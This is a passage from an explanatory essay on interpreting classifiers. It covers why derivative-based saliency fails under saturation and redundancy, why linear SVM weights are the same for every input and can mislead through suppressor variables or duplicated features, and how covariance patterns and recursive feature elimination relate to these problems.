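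Baehrens and colleagues found a related problem in Gaussian process classifiers, which give a probability of 0.5 far from the data. At the edge of a negative region, the gradient can point away from all the training examples because the probability rises towards 0.5 in that direction. They argue that this does little harm, since the vectors there are too short to be mistaken for strong influences. That is reasonable for comparing one input with another, but less reassuring for explaining a single remote input, where the features must be ranked by their derivatives even though all of them are small.

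### When either of two features is enough

Redundancy produces the same zeros. Suppose a film review is positive if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and let x₁ and x₂ record the two words. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that behaves like this, with the output

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

This is the earlier rectifier example with x₁ + x₂ in place of x. A review with both words has a sum of 2, so both derivatives are 0. Deleting one word reduces the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1. Deleting both words reduces the output to 0.

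The one-step difference fails here for a different reason than it did with the failed logins, because each word has only two possible values and can't change by more than one step. Even the smoothest formula for OR, the multilinear x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, doesn't help. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 when the other word is present. This matches the measured effect of deleting the first word, as it does for any multilinear score, but neither number measures the combined effect of the two words, which together account for the whole output.

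Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the expression "1 OR 1" to criticise methods that hide one value at a time. Hiding either value alone doesn't change the output, so these methods rate both as irrelevant. They solve this with Shapley values, which are computed over every subset of the features and give the two values equal credit. A feature can also look too important if both features are necessary. With "1 AND 1", removing either value lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2.

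Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found the OR pattern in the attention step of language models. In their example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the weighted average is 1. Removing the first attention score makes the softmax shift its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the average stays at 1. Removing the first two scores shifts the weight to the third position, and the average drops to 0.

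Their formula shows why the gradient vanishes too. If sⱼ is the weight of position j and gⱼ is how fast the output rises with that weight, the derivative with respect to the attention score of position j is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where the sum runs over the other positions. For the first position, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. A higher score for one position takes weight away from another that would have supplied the same information, so the gain and the loss cancel. Edin and colleagues report that this happened in all the language models they tested.

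Some methods that don't use derivatives also struggle with redundancy. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the full output. One method tended to select only one of the patches, because it searches for the smallest region that preserves the output.

### Is a zero derivative a mistake?

A zero derivative correctly describes the effect of small changes. At two failed logins, a miscount by one makes practically no difference to the output, and the derivative of 6·10⁻¹² reflects this. The derivative is therefore useful for checking whether a small measurement error could affect a decision. Sarpong and Commey attribute saturation and several other reported failures to using a method to answer questions it was not designed for.

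*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al.) proposes an axiom called "Sensitivity(a)". If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, an explanation must give that feature a nonzero value. The derivative violates this axiom in the rectifier example. But the axiom assumes that an explanation should compare the input with a baseline, which is part of the definition of a contribution. A defender of derivatives can accept the example and reply that a sensitivity score was never meant to be a contribution.

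This reply works better for continuous features than for discrete ones, which can't change by a small amount. The link in the email can only appear or disappear, and either change shifts the output by 0.9999. The reply also doesn't justify the common practice of reading a sensitivity map as a list of the features that produced the decision. At x = 2, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) and the constant function 1 have the same output and the same derivative, but only the first depends on x.

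## Why does a linear SVM get the same explanation for every input?

A linear SVM has no flat regions, so its derivatives are correct for changes of any size. But they are the same for every input, so they can't distinguish one decision from another.

### One gradient for all inputs

The score is f(x) = w·x + b, and its partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is the weight wᵢ. If several features change at once, by the amounts d = (d₁, d₂, …), the score changes by

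f(x + d) − f(x) = w·(x + d) + b − (w·x + b) = w·d.

The formula is exact for changes of any size, including changes to discrete features, and the effects of separate changes add up. But the formula doesn't contain x, so the gradient is w for every input, whether it barely gets a positive label, lies far inside the positive region, or gets a negative label. This follows from the score being linear, not from how an SVM is trained, so it applies to any other linear classifier.

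Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that has w = (2, 2) and b = 0:

| Input | Score | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 4 | (2, 2) | 6 and −2 |
| (−1, 3) | 4 | (2, 2) | −2 and 6 |

The score is positive because of x₁ for the input (3, −1) and because of x₂ for (−1, 3). The gradient is the same for both inputs, but the contributions wᵢxᵢ show the difference.

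Landecker and colleagues write the contribution in terms of the support vectors. If V is a support vector and α_V its coefficient (positive or negative according to its class), the contribution of feature i is

xᵢ · Σ α_V Vᵢ,

where the sum is simply wᵢ. For example, the small SVM trained on (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 3) has w = (0.5, 0.5), so the contributions for the input (4, 3) are 2 and 1.5, and adding the offset of −1 gives its score of 2.5. Landecker and colleagues trained their own SVM with b fixed at 0, so they had no offset to account for.

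### Words in a text

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, compare the two kinds of explanation for a linear SVM that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Each topic has its own weights and offset. The sensitivity score of word i is

wᵢ²,

and its contribution is

wᵢxᵢ + b/D,

where xᵢ depends on how often the word occurs in the post and how rare it is in general, and D is the number of different words in the post. Dividing the offset among these words makes the contributions add up to the score.

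An invented spam filter checks emails for the words "prize", "free", "meeting" and "offer". Its weights are w = (3, 1, −2, 0.5), its offset is b = −1.5, and a positive score means spam. An email that contains "prize" and "free" but not the other two is x = (1, 1, 0, 0), so its score is 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5.

| Word | In the email? | Weight | Squared sensitivity | Weight × value | Score after deleting or adding the word |
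|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | yes | 3 | 9 | 3 | −0.5 |
| free | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| meeting | no | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| offer | no | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |

Squared sensitivity ranks "meeting" as the second most important word, although the email doesn't contain it. This ranking is correct for possible changes to the email, since adding "meeting" would lower the score by 2 and deleting "free" would lower it by only 1, though only deleting "prize" would change the label. But the ranking is misleading as a list of what made the email look like spam, and squaring also hides that "meeting" counts against spam.

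All 16 possible combinations of the four words get the sensitivity scores 9, 1, 4 and 0.25, including the email with none of the words. That email is labeled "not spam" because its score is −1.5, which comes entirely from the offset, and the offset doesn't appear in the gradient.

Dividing the offset among the words has a drawback too, because a word that raises the spam score can seem to count against spam. In the email with "prize" and "free", each word gets −0.75 of the offset, and the contributions become 2.25 and 0.25. In an email with "prize" and "offer", they are 2.25 and −0.25, although the presence of "offer" raises the score by 0.5. Listing the offset separately avoids this.

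On real posts, the rankings by sensitivity and by contribution often disagree. Arras and colleagues found that the word with the highest sensitivity score also had the highest contribution in 50.9% of posts. The top two words matched in 23.1%, the top three in 7.3% and the top four in 1.6%. The researchers presumably ranked only the words in each post, since otherwise the same word would have had the highest sensitivity score in every post on a topic. If so, the rankings differ a lot even when absent words are excluded.

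One reason is that contributions depend on how often a word occurs. The word "she" was among the 20 with the highest contributions to the medicine topic because one post used it 18 times. When Arras and colleagues listed the top words for a whole topic instead of a single post, they saw no qualitative difference between the two methods, which makes sense because the weights describe the classifier as a whole.

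The gradient is constant only with respect to the features that the SVM receives. Landecker and colleagues use a nonlinear network to turn pixels into features for their SVM, so the derivatives with respect to the pixels could still vary from image to image. Arras and colleagues scale the values for each post so that their squares sum to 1. Suppose a post has two words, both with a weight of 1, and scaling changes their values from 3 and 4 to 0.6 and 0.8. Deleting the first word and scaling again raises the other value from 0.8 to 1, so the score falls by 0.4, although the first word contributed 0.6.

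### How far would a feature have to move?

The weights don't show how close an input is to the boundary. If only feature i changes, by an amount δ, the score reaches 0 when f(x) + wᵢδ = 0, so

δ = −f(x)/wᵢ.

For the spam email, the required changes are −0.83 for "prize", −2.5 for "free", +1.25 for "meeting" and −5 for "offer". But a word can only be added or deleted, which changes its value by +1 or −1. Deleting "prize" is a larger change than required, but deleting "free" or adding "meeting" is too small a change. "Offer" is already absent, so its value cannot decrease.

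A present-or-absent feature can therefore change the label only if its weight is larger than the score in absolute value and flipping the feature moves the score toward zero. For a feature with a limited range, the required value, xᵢ − f(x)/wᵢ, must lie within that range.

Simonyan and colleagues also justify their saliency maps by saying that the derivative indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. This is true for a linear score if the pixels can change freely. Each feature must change by the required change in score divided by the feature's weight, so the feature with the largest weight always needs the smallest change. The size of these changes depends on the input, but the ranking of the features is the same for every input.

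Limits on feature values can change the ranking. Suppose two pixels have values between 0 and 1, and the score is 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.4. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.8, the score is 0.6. To reach the boundary, x₁ would have to fall by 0.3, but it can fall by only 0.1. x₂ would have to fall by 0.6, which is possible from 0.8, so only the pixel with the smaller weight can change the label on its own.

If all the features can change together, the shortest distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/√(w·w), or 0.66 for the spam email. The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.47, 0.82, 0.35, −0.09), which is not a possible email. Baehrens and colleagues suggested distances to the boundary as a future remedy for zero gradients and expected them to take a lot of computation. They are easy to compute for a linear SVM, but the shortest path still runs along w or −w for every input.

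### Would another output help?

Differentiating the predicted label instead of the SVM's score doesn't help. As with the pump, the label's derivatives are zero away from the decision boundary, so every input there would still get the same explanation, with a sensitivity of zero for every feature.

A more promising option is a probability. The usual way to get one from an SVM is a method by John Platt, which Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, describe and improve. It fits the curve

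p = 1/(1 + e^(A·f(x) + B))

to examples whose classes are known, choosing A and B so that the probabilities match these classes as well as possible. A is normally negative, so that a higher score gives a higher probability. By the chain rule,

∂p/∂xᵢ = −A · p(1 − p) · wᵢ.

As with the plain logistic function, the factor in front of wᵢ is the same for every feature. With A = −2 and B = 0, the email with "prize" and "free" has a probability of 0.993, and its derivatives are 0.040, 0.013, −0.027 and 0.007. Adding "meeting" lowers the probability to 0.731 and makes the derivatives about 30 times larger, at 1.18, 0.39, −0.79 and 0.20. The derivatives stay in the ratio 3 : 1 : −2 : 0.5, and their overall size depends only on the probability, which the user already has.

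Using the probability also reintroduces saturation. Deleting "prize" from the original email lowers the probability by 0.72, but the derivative predicts a drop of only 0.04.

Platt's method is also prone to rounding errors. Lin and colleagues point out that with A = −64, B = 0 and a score of 1, an ordinary program rounds 1 − p to exactly 0. Using this value in the formula above would give every feature a derivative of zero. Lin and colleagues avoid the error by computing 1 − p differently.

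The label and the probability can also disagree, according to *Support Vector Machines*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library. The label changes at a score of 0, but the fitted curve reaches 0.5 at a score of −B/A, which need not be 0. With A = −2 and B = 0.4, an email with a score of 0.1 gets the label "spam" but a spam probability of 0.45.

The smoothed labels that Baehrens and colleagues used give different explanations for different inputs, even for a linear SVM, but the differences come from the positions of the training examples, not from the SVM. For example, the SVM trained on (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 3) gives its two features equal weights. With Gaussians of width 1, the smoothed derivatives of the two features are practically equal at (0, 0), but at (4, 3) the derivative for x₁ is about 1.3 times the one for x₂. Deleting the example at (4, 3) leaves the SVM unchanged but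 makes the smoothed derivatives equal everywhere.

### Units and retraining

A weight depends on the unit of its feature, just as the pump's derivative for temperature does. Converting a length from metres to centimetres divides its weight by 100 and its squared sensitivity by 10,000.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows how much this can matter, using a linear model that predicts the logarithm of hourly wages. (It is a regression model rather than a classifier, but the arithmetic is the same.) The largest weight, −0.117, belongs to not being a union member, while a year of work experience has a weight of only 0.035. But experience varies by decades and union membership only between 0 and 1. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, a measure of how widely the feature varies, gives roughly 0.43 for experience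 and −0.045 for non-membership. This solves the problem of units, but the corrected numbers are still the same for every worker.

*Explaining Support Vector Machines* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016) combines both kinds of information in a chart for uses such as medical diagnosis. Each feature has a bar whose colours show the contribution of every possible value. The range of colours shows how much the feature can matter across patients, and the colour at one patient's value shows its contribution for that patient. The contributions add up to a score, which Platt's method converts to a risk.

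Changing the units after training only rewrites the same classifier, but changing them before training usually produces a different one, because the SVM minimises w·w/2, which depends on the units. Suppose the first feature in the small training set is recorded in a unit ten times smaller. The examples become (0, 0), (20, 2) and (40, 3), and training gives w ≈ (0.099, 0.0099) and b = −1. In the original units, these weights are 0.99 and 0.0099, whereas the original SVM had 0.5 and 0.5. The first feature now has 100 times the weight of the second, although the data contain the same information.

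The two SVMs also classify some inputs differently. The original gives (0, 3) a score of 0.5, and the retrained one gives it −0.97.

For this reason, scikit-learn strongly recommends scaling the features before training, for instance to a range of 0 to 1 or to a standard deviation of 1. Scaling makes the weights easier to compare, but different scaling methods can produce different SVMs, so the ranking of the weights depends partly on which method was chosen.

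Adding a constant to a feature before training normally does not change the weights, because the offset b can compensate for it and is not penalised. LinearSVC, scikit-learn's faster program for linear SVMs, is an exception because it also penalises the offset.

### Is the constant gradient a wrong answer?

A linear SVM responds to changes in the same way everywhere, so an accurate description of its response must be the same for every input. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. Someone deciding where to put another dollar needs the weights, 1.05 and 10. But if they have already put 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, and want to know where the predicted capital comes from, the answer is 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second.

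This reply works for questions about changes to the score. But, as with zero derivatives, it doesn't justify the still common practice of reading the gradient as a record of what the classifier used. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large derivative as one the network is "looking at". By that reading, a linear classifier would be looking at the same pixels in every photograph, including black ones whose value of 0 adds nothing to the score. The weights don't directly describe the data either, since training can give a feature a large weight just to cancel noise in another.

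Contributions have the weakness that, unlike the gradient, they depend on where zero lies. With a baseline of zero, all five contribution methods that Ancona and colleagues compare reduce to wᵢxᵢ for a linear score, but this agreement doesn't make zero the right baseline. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues add a constant mᵢ to each feature and replace the offset b with b − w·m. The scores and derivatives stay the same, but the contribution of feature i changes from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ).

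Kindermans and colleagues tested this on two networks for recognising digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The networks had the same weights, predictions and gradient maps, but their maps of gradient times input differed. The researchers also made a pattern of checkered boxes appear in the explanation of a digit by adding the pattern to every input and correcting the offsets.

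The same thing can happen in the spam filter. If its programmer records "meeting" as 1 when the word is absent and 0 when it is present, changes the weight from −2 to 2, and changes the offset from −1.5 to −3.5, every email keeps its score. But in the email with "prize" and "free", the absence of "meeting" now contributes 2, which is more than the 1 from "free". The squared sensitivities gave the same order. The objection to ranking an absent word second therefore depends on counting absence as zero. That is natural for words, but Van Belle and colleagues, for example, shift the contributions so that each feature's lowest one is zero, which would also give the absence of "meeting" 2 points.

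However, moving a feature's zero point doesn't change the difference between its contributions for two inputs. For inputs x and x′, the contributions of feature i differ by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so any constant added to both inputs cancels out. In the example by Landecker and colleagues, the differences between (3, −1) and (−1, 3) are 8 for x₁ and −8 for x₂, while the gradients are identical.

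## Do a linear SVM's weights show which features carry information about the class?

The weights of a linear SVM describe exactly how its score responds to each feature, but a large weight does not necessarily mean that the feature differs between the classes. Researchers often assume it does, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call a widespread misconception in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In brain imaging, for example, researchers train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart and then treat the places with large weights as the ones involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

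### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that a sensor on a pump picks up vibration from a fault together with vibration from the floor, and that a second sensor measures only the floor. Let y be 1 for a faulty pump and −1 for a sound one, and let the floor's vibration n be 1 or −1 relative to its average. The two readings are x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, which gives four equally common cases:

| Pump | x₁ (pump sensor) | x₂ (floor sensor) | x₁ − x₂ |
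|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| faulty | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| sound | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| sound | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The floor sensor reads 1 and −1 equally often in both classes, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. The pump sensor can read 0 in either class, so a classifier that uses only x₁ gets at most three of the four cases right. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise and leaves y.

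The SVM finds this solution. The constraints for (0, −1) and (0, 1) are −w₂ + b ≥ 1 and −w₂ − b ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₂ ≤ −1. Adding the other two constraints gives 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, so w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest w that meets both conditions is (1, −1), with b = 0, and both features get a squared sensitivity of 1.

The floor reading is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the class but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. The features' contributions to the score don't show that the floor reading is unrelated to the class. For the faulty pump at (0, −1), the pump sensor contributes 0 and the floor sensor contributes the whole score of 1.

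A suppressor can even get the larger weight. Suppose that x₁ contains the class signal plus noise with standard deviation s₁, that x₂ contains only noise with standard deviation s₂, and that the correlation between the two noises is c. For normally distributed noise, the best linear classifier has

w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂,

according to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The 2013 paper has an example in which this ratio is 2. The informative feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the suppressor one of 0.04, but the suppressor's squared sensitivity is four times as large. Using both features raises the correlation to 0.92, so the weight is well earned. The factor of two does depend on the units: with both features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor's weight would be only 0.43 times the other one. But no choice of units makes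 it zero.

The sign of a weight can also be misleading. If the floor sensor also picks up half of the fault signal, its reading is n + 0.5y, which averages 0.5 for faulty pumps and −0.5 for sound ones. The SVM's weights are then (2, −2). A higher floor reading alone is now evidence of a fault, but it still lowers the score.

Suppressors can also occur under less idealized conditions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. Lighting can be a suppressor in photographs.

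### Multiplying the weights by the covariance

The weights (1, −1) can also come from data without a suppressor. Suppose the positive examples are (1, 0) and (0, −1) and the negative ones are (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The SVM has the same weights and offset as before, but x₂ now differs between the classes, averaging −0.5 in the positive class and 0.5 in the negative one. So no method that uses only the weights can distinguish a suppressor from an informative feature, and any correction has to use the data.

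Haufe and colleagues propose one for linear models. They call w a filter, since it specifies how to combine the features to extract a signal. What the surgeon needs is the pattern, which describes how strongly that signal appears in each feature. To get it, they write the data as

x = a·s + ε,

where s is the score, a is the pattern and ε is everything else in the features (with all averages shifted to zero). If ε is uncorrelated with s, only one pattern fits:

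a = Σw / Var(s).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the table of their variances and covariances, and Var(s) is the variance of the score. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the score.

In the pump example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. So Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The variance of the score is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), and the floor sensor correctly drops out. The correction also works for the two variations above:

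| Data | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Floor sensor measures only the floor | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Floor sensor also picks up half of the fault | (2, −2) | (1, 0.5) |
| Both features informative and uncorrelated | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

In the last row, the weights would have been safe to read directly. If the features are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the feature's weight times its variance, divided by Var(s), so the entry is zero exactly when the weight is zero. Haufe and colleagues say that the features in real brain-imaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

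The formula holds for any linear score, but the pattern shows where the *score* appears in the features. As Haufe and colleagues point out, it shows where the class appears only if the model has properly isolated the class signal. An SVM with a small penalty constant C may not do so. With C = 0.1, training on the four pump cases gives w = (0.4, 0), because a small C favors a short w over separating the classes. The score is then 0.4(y + n), which still contains the floor's vibration, and the pattern is (2.5, 1.25). The correction has wrongly given the floor sensor a nonzero value, although its weight was 0.

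Taking the covariance of each feature with the true class instead of the score avoids this. In the pump example, it gives (1, 0) whatever the value of C. Haufe and colleagues describe this covariance as an approximation to the pattern, which is exact for models fitted by least squares. But it is an ordinary feature-by-feature comparison of the two classes, so it would be the same for any classifier trained on the data, including a bad one.

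Covariance also misses some differences between classes. If a feature is always 0 in one class and equally often 1 and −1 in the other, it separates them perfectly, but its covariance with the class is zero.

### From linear models to neural networks

A linear model is the simplest neural network, so a method that highlights suppressors in linear models can't, in general, be guaranteed not to do so in larger networks. *Explainable AI needs formalization* defines a test for this problem, called the statistical association property. A method has the property if it gives a nonzero value only to features that, taken alone, are statistically associated with the class.

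The gradient fails the test because, for a linear model, it equals w. The paper credits this analysis to a study by Kindermans and co-workers, separate from the one in which they added constants to the inputs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes many other methods on two-feature problems like the pump example. Most of them also give the suppressor a nonzero value, including LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and integrated gradients, which add up derivatives along a path from a baseline. Whether Shapley values do so can depend on how one defines the absence of a feature.

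Experiments agree with the algebra. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used artificial data built so that the informative features were known, and found that various explanation methods did not reject the suppressors. The same research group later extended the approach to nonlinear image problems, brain scans with artificial lesions, and texts with a known gender signal. However, the 2021 study says that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

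The 2026 revision of *Explainable AI needs formalization* also describes two extensions of the covariance correction to nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal. Both have the association property under stated conditions, and both improved results on nonlinear benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the benchmarks count a highlighted suppressor as an error, which is the point in dispute. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence of how the methods behave, but they can't settle how an explanation should treat a suppressor.

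### Duplicated features share their weight

Correlation between features can also make an informative feature look unimportant. With a single feature, one positive example at 1 and one negative example at −1, the SVM has w = 1 and b = 0. If the dataset contains the same feature twice, the examples become (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and any weights that add up to 1 give the same scores. The SVM solution is the shortest such weight vector, (0.5, 0.5). Each copy's squared sensitivity is therefore 0.25 instead of 1, although the feature is as informative as before. With k copies, each squared sensitivity is 1/k².

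This can change how features rank. In the example with two informative, uncorrelated features, both have a squared sensitivity of 1. If x₂ appears twice, the weights become (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the squared sensitivities become 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so a reader would conclude that x₁ matters four times as much as any other feature. Real features are rarely exact copies, but strongly correlated ones, such as the radius and area of a cell, share their weight in much the same way.

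The covariance correction doesn't have this problem. For the examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it gives both copies a value of 1, the same value it gives the single feature.

Another remedy is to look at more than one classifier. In *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds*, Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2017) first train an SVM that penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the squared length of the weight vector. With this penalty, the weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) are equally good solutions for the duplicated feature. For each feature, they then compute the smallest and largest absolute weight it can have in any linear classifier that fits the training data about as well with similarly small weights. For a duplicated feature, the smallest value is 0, because a classifier can use the other copy instead. If the smallest value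 is above 0, every such classifier uses the feature.

Göpfert and colleagues applied this to a dataset of breast tumours with 30 features that describe cell nuclei. The features are highly redundant, since they record the average, the standard error and the worst value of ten properties, such as radius, perimeter and area. All 30 ranges ran from 0 to a positive value, so no feature was useless and none was indispensable. Removing any one feature and retraining did not make the classifier worse. When they kept only the worst values, the one for texture became indispensable. A single list of weights does not show whether a feature is useless, replaceable or indispensable.

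### Can a relevant feature get a weight of zero?

*A Theoretical Characterization of Linear SVM-Based Feature Selection* (Hardin, Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2004) proved that, with unlimited training data, a linear SVM gives every irrelevant feature a weight of zero, whether or not the SVM allows training errors. This seems to contradict the pump example, where the floor sensor has a weight of −1.

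The two results are compatible because "irrelevant" has a stricter meaning here. In the standard definitions, which Göpfert and colleagues set out, a feature is *strongly relevant* if it adds information about the class even when all the other features are known. It is *weakly relevant* if it adds nothing to the full set of other features but would add something to a smaller set. Otherwise it is *irrelevant*. The floor sensor is strongly relevant. When the pump sensor reads 0, the chance of a fault is one half, and the floor reading changes it to 0 or 1. Each copy of a duplicated feature is weakly relevant, and a linear SVM does give such copies weights.

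The guarantee also requires unlimited data. Suppose there is one training example per class, the first feature is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second feature is a coin flip recorded as 1 or −1. Half the time the two flips differ, and the SVM then gives the coin flip as large a weight as the first feature. Larger samples shrink such weights but don't necessarily remove them. In one of Göpfert and colleagues' tests, only 3 of 14 features were relevant and there were 512 examples. They counted a feature as selected if its weight was above 0.00001. A linear classifier with the usual squared penalty picked out the relevant features with a precision of 0.21, the same as if it had selected all 14. In practice, a nonzero weight is therefore very weak evidence that a feature is relevant, even under the broader definition of relevance.

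Hardin and colleagues showed that a linear SVM may also make the reverse error and give a weight of zero to a strongly relevant feature. For example, let x₁ be the result of a medical test, 1 or −1, and let x₂ be 1 if the blood sample was fresh and −1 if it was old. Half of the patients are ill, and freshness has nothing to do with who is ill. The test is right 90% of the time for fresh samples and 60% of the time for old ones.

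Freshness is strongly relevant, since for a patient with a positive result it changes the probability of illness from 0.6 to 0.9. But the better guess is to follow the test whether or not the sample is fresh. With unlimited data, the average training penalty for a given combination of features is lowest at a score of 1 if illness is more likely than not, and at −1 if it is less likely, regardless of how far the probability is from 0.5. The score f(x) = x₁ reaches this minimum for all four combinations, so the SVM has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Its labels are as accurate as possible, but a doctor could not tell from its weights that the age of the sample matters.

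*Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (Strobl and Visweswaran, 2015) describes the same situation in regression, where one variable determines the average of the outcome and another determines only its spread. A method that predicts the average needs only the first variable.

A feature can also get zero weight because its effect isn't linear. Suppose the class is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. The two features together determine the class, but a linear SVM trained on the four combinations of 1 and −1 gives both a weight of zero.

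### Removing features by their squared weights

The best-known use of squared weights is to choose features rather than to explain decisions. Guyon, Weston and colleagues, in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, introduced recursive feature elimination in 2002. They wanted diagnostic tests based on a few genes, and had measurements of thousands of genes from a few dozen patients. The procedure has three steps, repeated until no features are left:

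1. Train a linear SVM.
2. Compute wᵢ² for every remaining feature.
3. Remove the feature with the smallest value.

Guyon and colleagues justify wᵢ² by analyzing the sensitivity of the training objective, w·w/2, rather than that of the score. Setting feature i's weight to zero changes the objective by wᵢ²/2. For a linear SVM, this is half the squared derivative of the score with respect to the feature, but for a nonlinear model that relationship generally wouldn't hold.

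Recursive elimination retrains after each removal because wᵢ² estimates the effect of removing one feature at a time. With the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) from the duplicated feature, removing the two lowest-ranked features at once would discard both copies and all their information. Recursive elimination instead removes one copy and retrains, and the remaining copy's weight returns to −1. This makes the method good at producing short lists without duplicates, but it also means that a gene's absence from the list is no evidence that the gene is unrelated to the disease.

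In early tests on leukemia, it needed only two genes to classify every patient correctly when each was left out of training in turn. The baseline, which ranked genes one by one by their correlation with the class, needed 64 genes and still made one error. For colon cancer, four genes gave an accuracy of 98%, compared with 86% for the baseline. With so few patients, these figures can be too optimistic if data from the test patients were also used to select the genes.

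Rakotomamonjy (2003), in *Variable Selection Using SVM-based Criteria*, got consistently good results from similar criteria, based on the length of w and how it responds to each variable. Chang and Lin (2008), in *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM*, also found simple rankings from linear SVMs effective in a prediction competition on causal data.

This record supports using squared weights to reduce the number of features while keeping a classifier accurate. It doesn't support Guyon and colleagues' further claim that the largest weights in a well-performing classifier belong to the most informative features. Elimination would rightly keep the floor sensor, because the classifier gets a quarter of the cases wrong without it. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010) compared selection methods designed to find causes with methods that are not, and concluded that features chosen by the second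 kind have no causal interpretation, even when they predict extremely well.

### Should an explanation mention a suppressor?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that an explanation should highlight only features associated with the class, because people use explanations for purposes that require it. Otherwise, a doctor who checks whether a model relies on sensible symptoms may reject a good model because its explanation highlights an irrelevant symptom. A scientist may follow up a highlighted gene that has nothing to do with the disease. Someone who changes a highlighted feature to change the outcome may change only the model's output.

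The paper also questions whether a model "uses" a suppressor. If the floor under a faulty pump becomes quieter, both readings fall, from (2, 1) to (0, −1), and the score stays at 1. The weight of −1 cancels the floor's vibration, so the model's output doesn't depend on it.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a classifier should report what the classifier responds to. The score depends on the floor sensor's reading, even though it does not depend on the floor itself. If that sensor gets stuck at 1, a faulty pump with readings of (0, −1) appears as (0, 1), so its score drops from 1 to −1 and its label becomes "sound". An engineer who had seen only the pattern (1, 0) might not maintain the floor sensor. The usual tests of explanations, which remove a feature and check whether accuracy drops, also count the floor sensor as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as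 a defect of the tests, but they give the right answer for the engineer's purpose.

The association property is also too strict for some of its intended purposes. In the example where the class depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, neither feature alone is associated with the class. A method with the property would have to give both features a value of zero, even when explaining a nonlinear model that had learned the rule perfectly. Yet the paper says that people hope to use explanations to discover complex interactions between genes.

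Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specified, and the paper accepts that a developer who wants to drop unused features needs different information from a regulator or a doctor. Göpfert and colleagues also separate a feature's relevance to the class from its relevance to a particular classifier. For a linear SVM, it is easy to report both the weight and the covariance with the class. Suppose a hiring model gives a nonzero weight to an applicant's sex. The weight alone doesn't show why. If sex is also associated with job performance in the training data, the model may be using it as evidence. If it isn't, the model may be correcting another feature, such as a test on which men and women with the same ability score differently.

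## How well have derivative scores predicted measured effects?

Many experiments have tested derivative scores on trained models, but few compare a derivative with the measured effect of a change. Most check the scores against something easier to obtain, such as chemical knowledge or the known source of a sentence. The most direct comparisons come from work on language models, where researchers estimate an effect from a gradient and then measure it.

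### Substructure counts in molecules

The mutagenicity study by Baehrens and colleagues probably has the best result for derivatives on discrete features. They used 6,512 chemical compounds with known results in the Ames test, a standard laboratory test for mutations, and described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed the gradient of the predicted probability of mutagenicity at each of the other 4,512. Given one mutagenic and one harmless compound at random, the classifier assigns the higher probability to the mutagenic one about 84% of the time.

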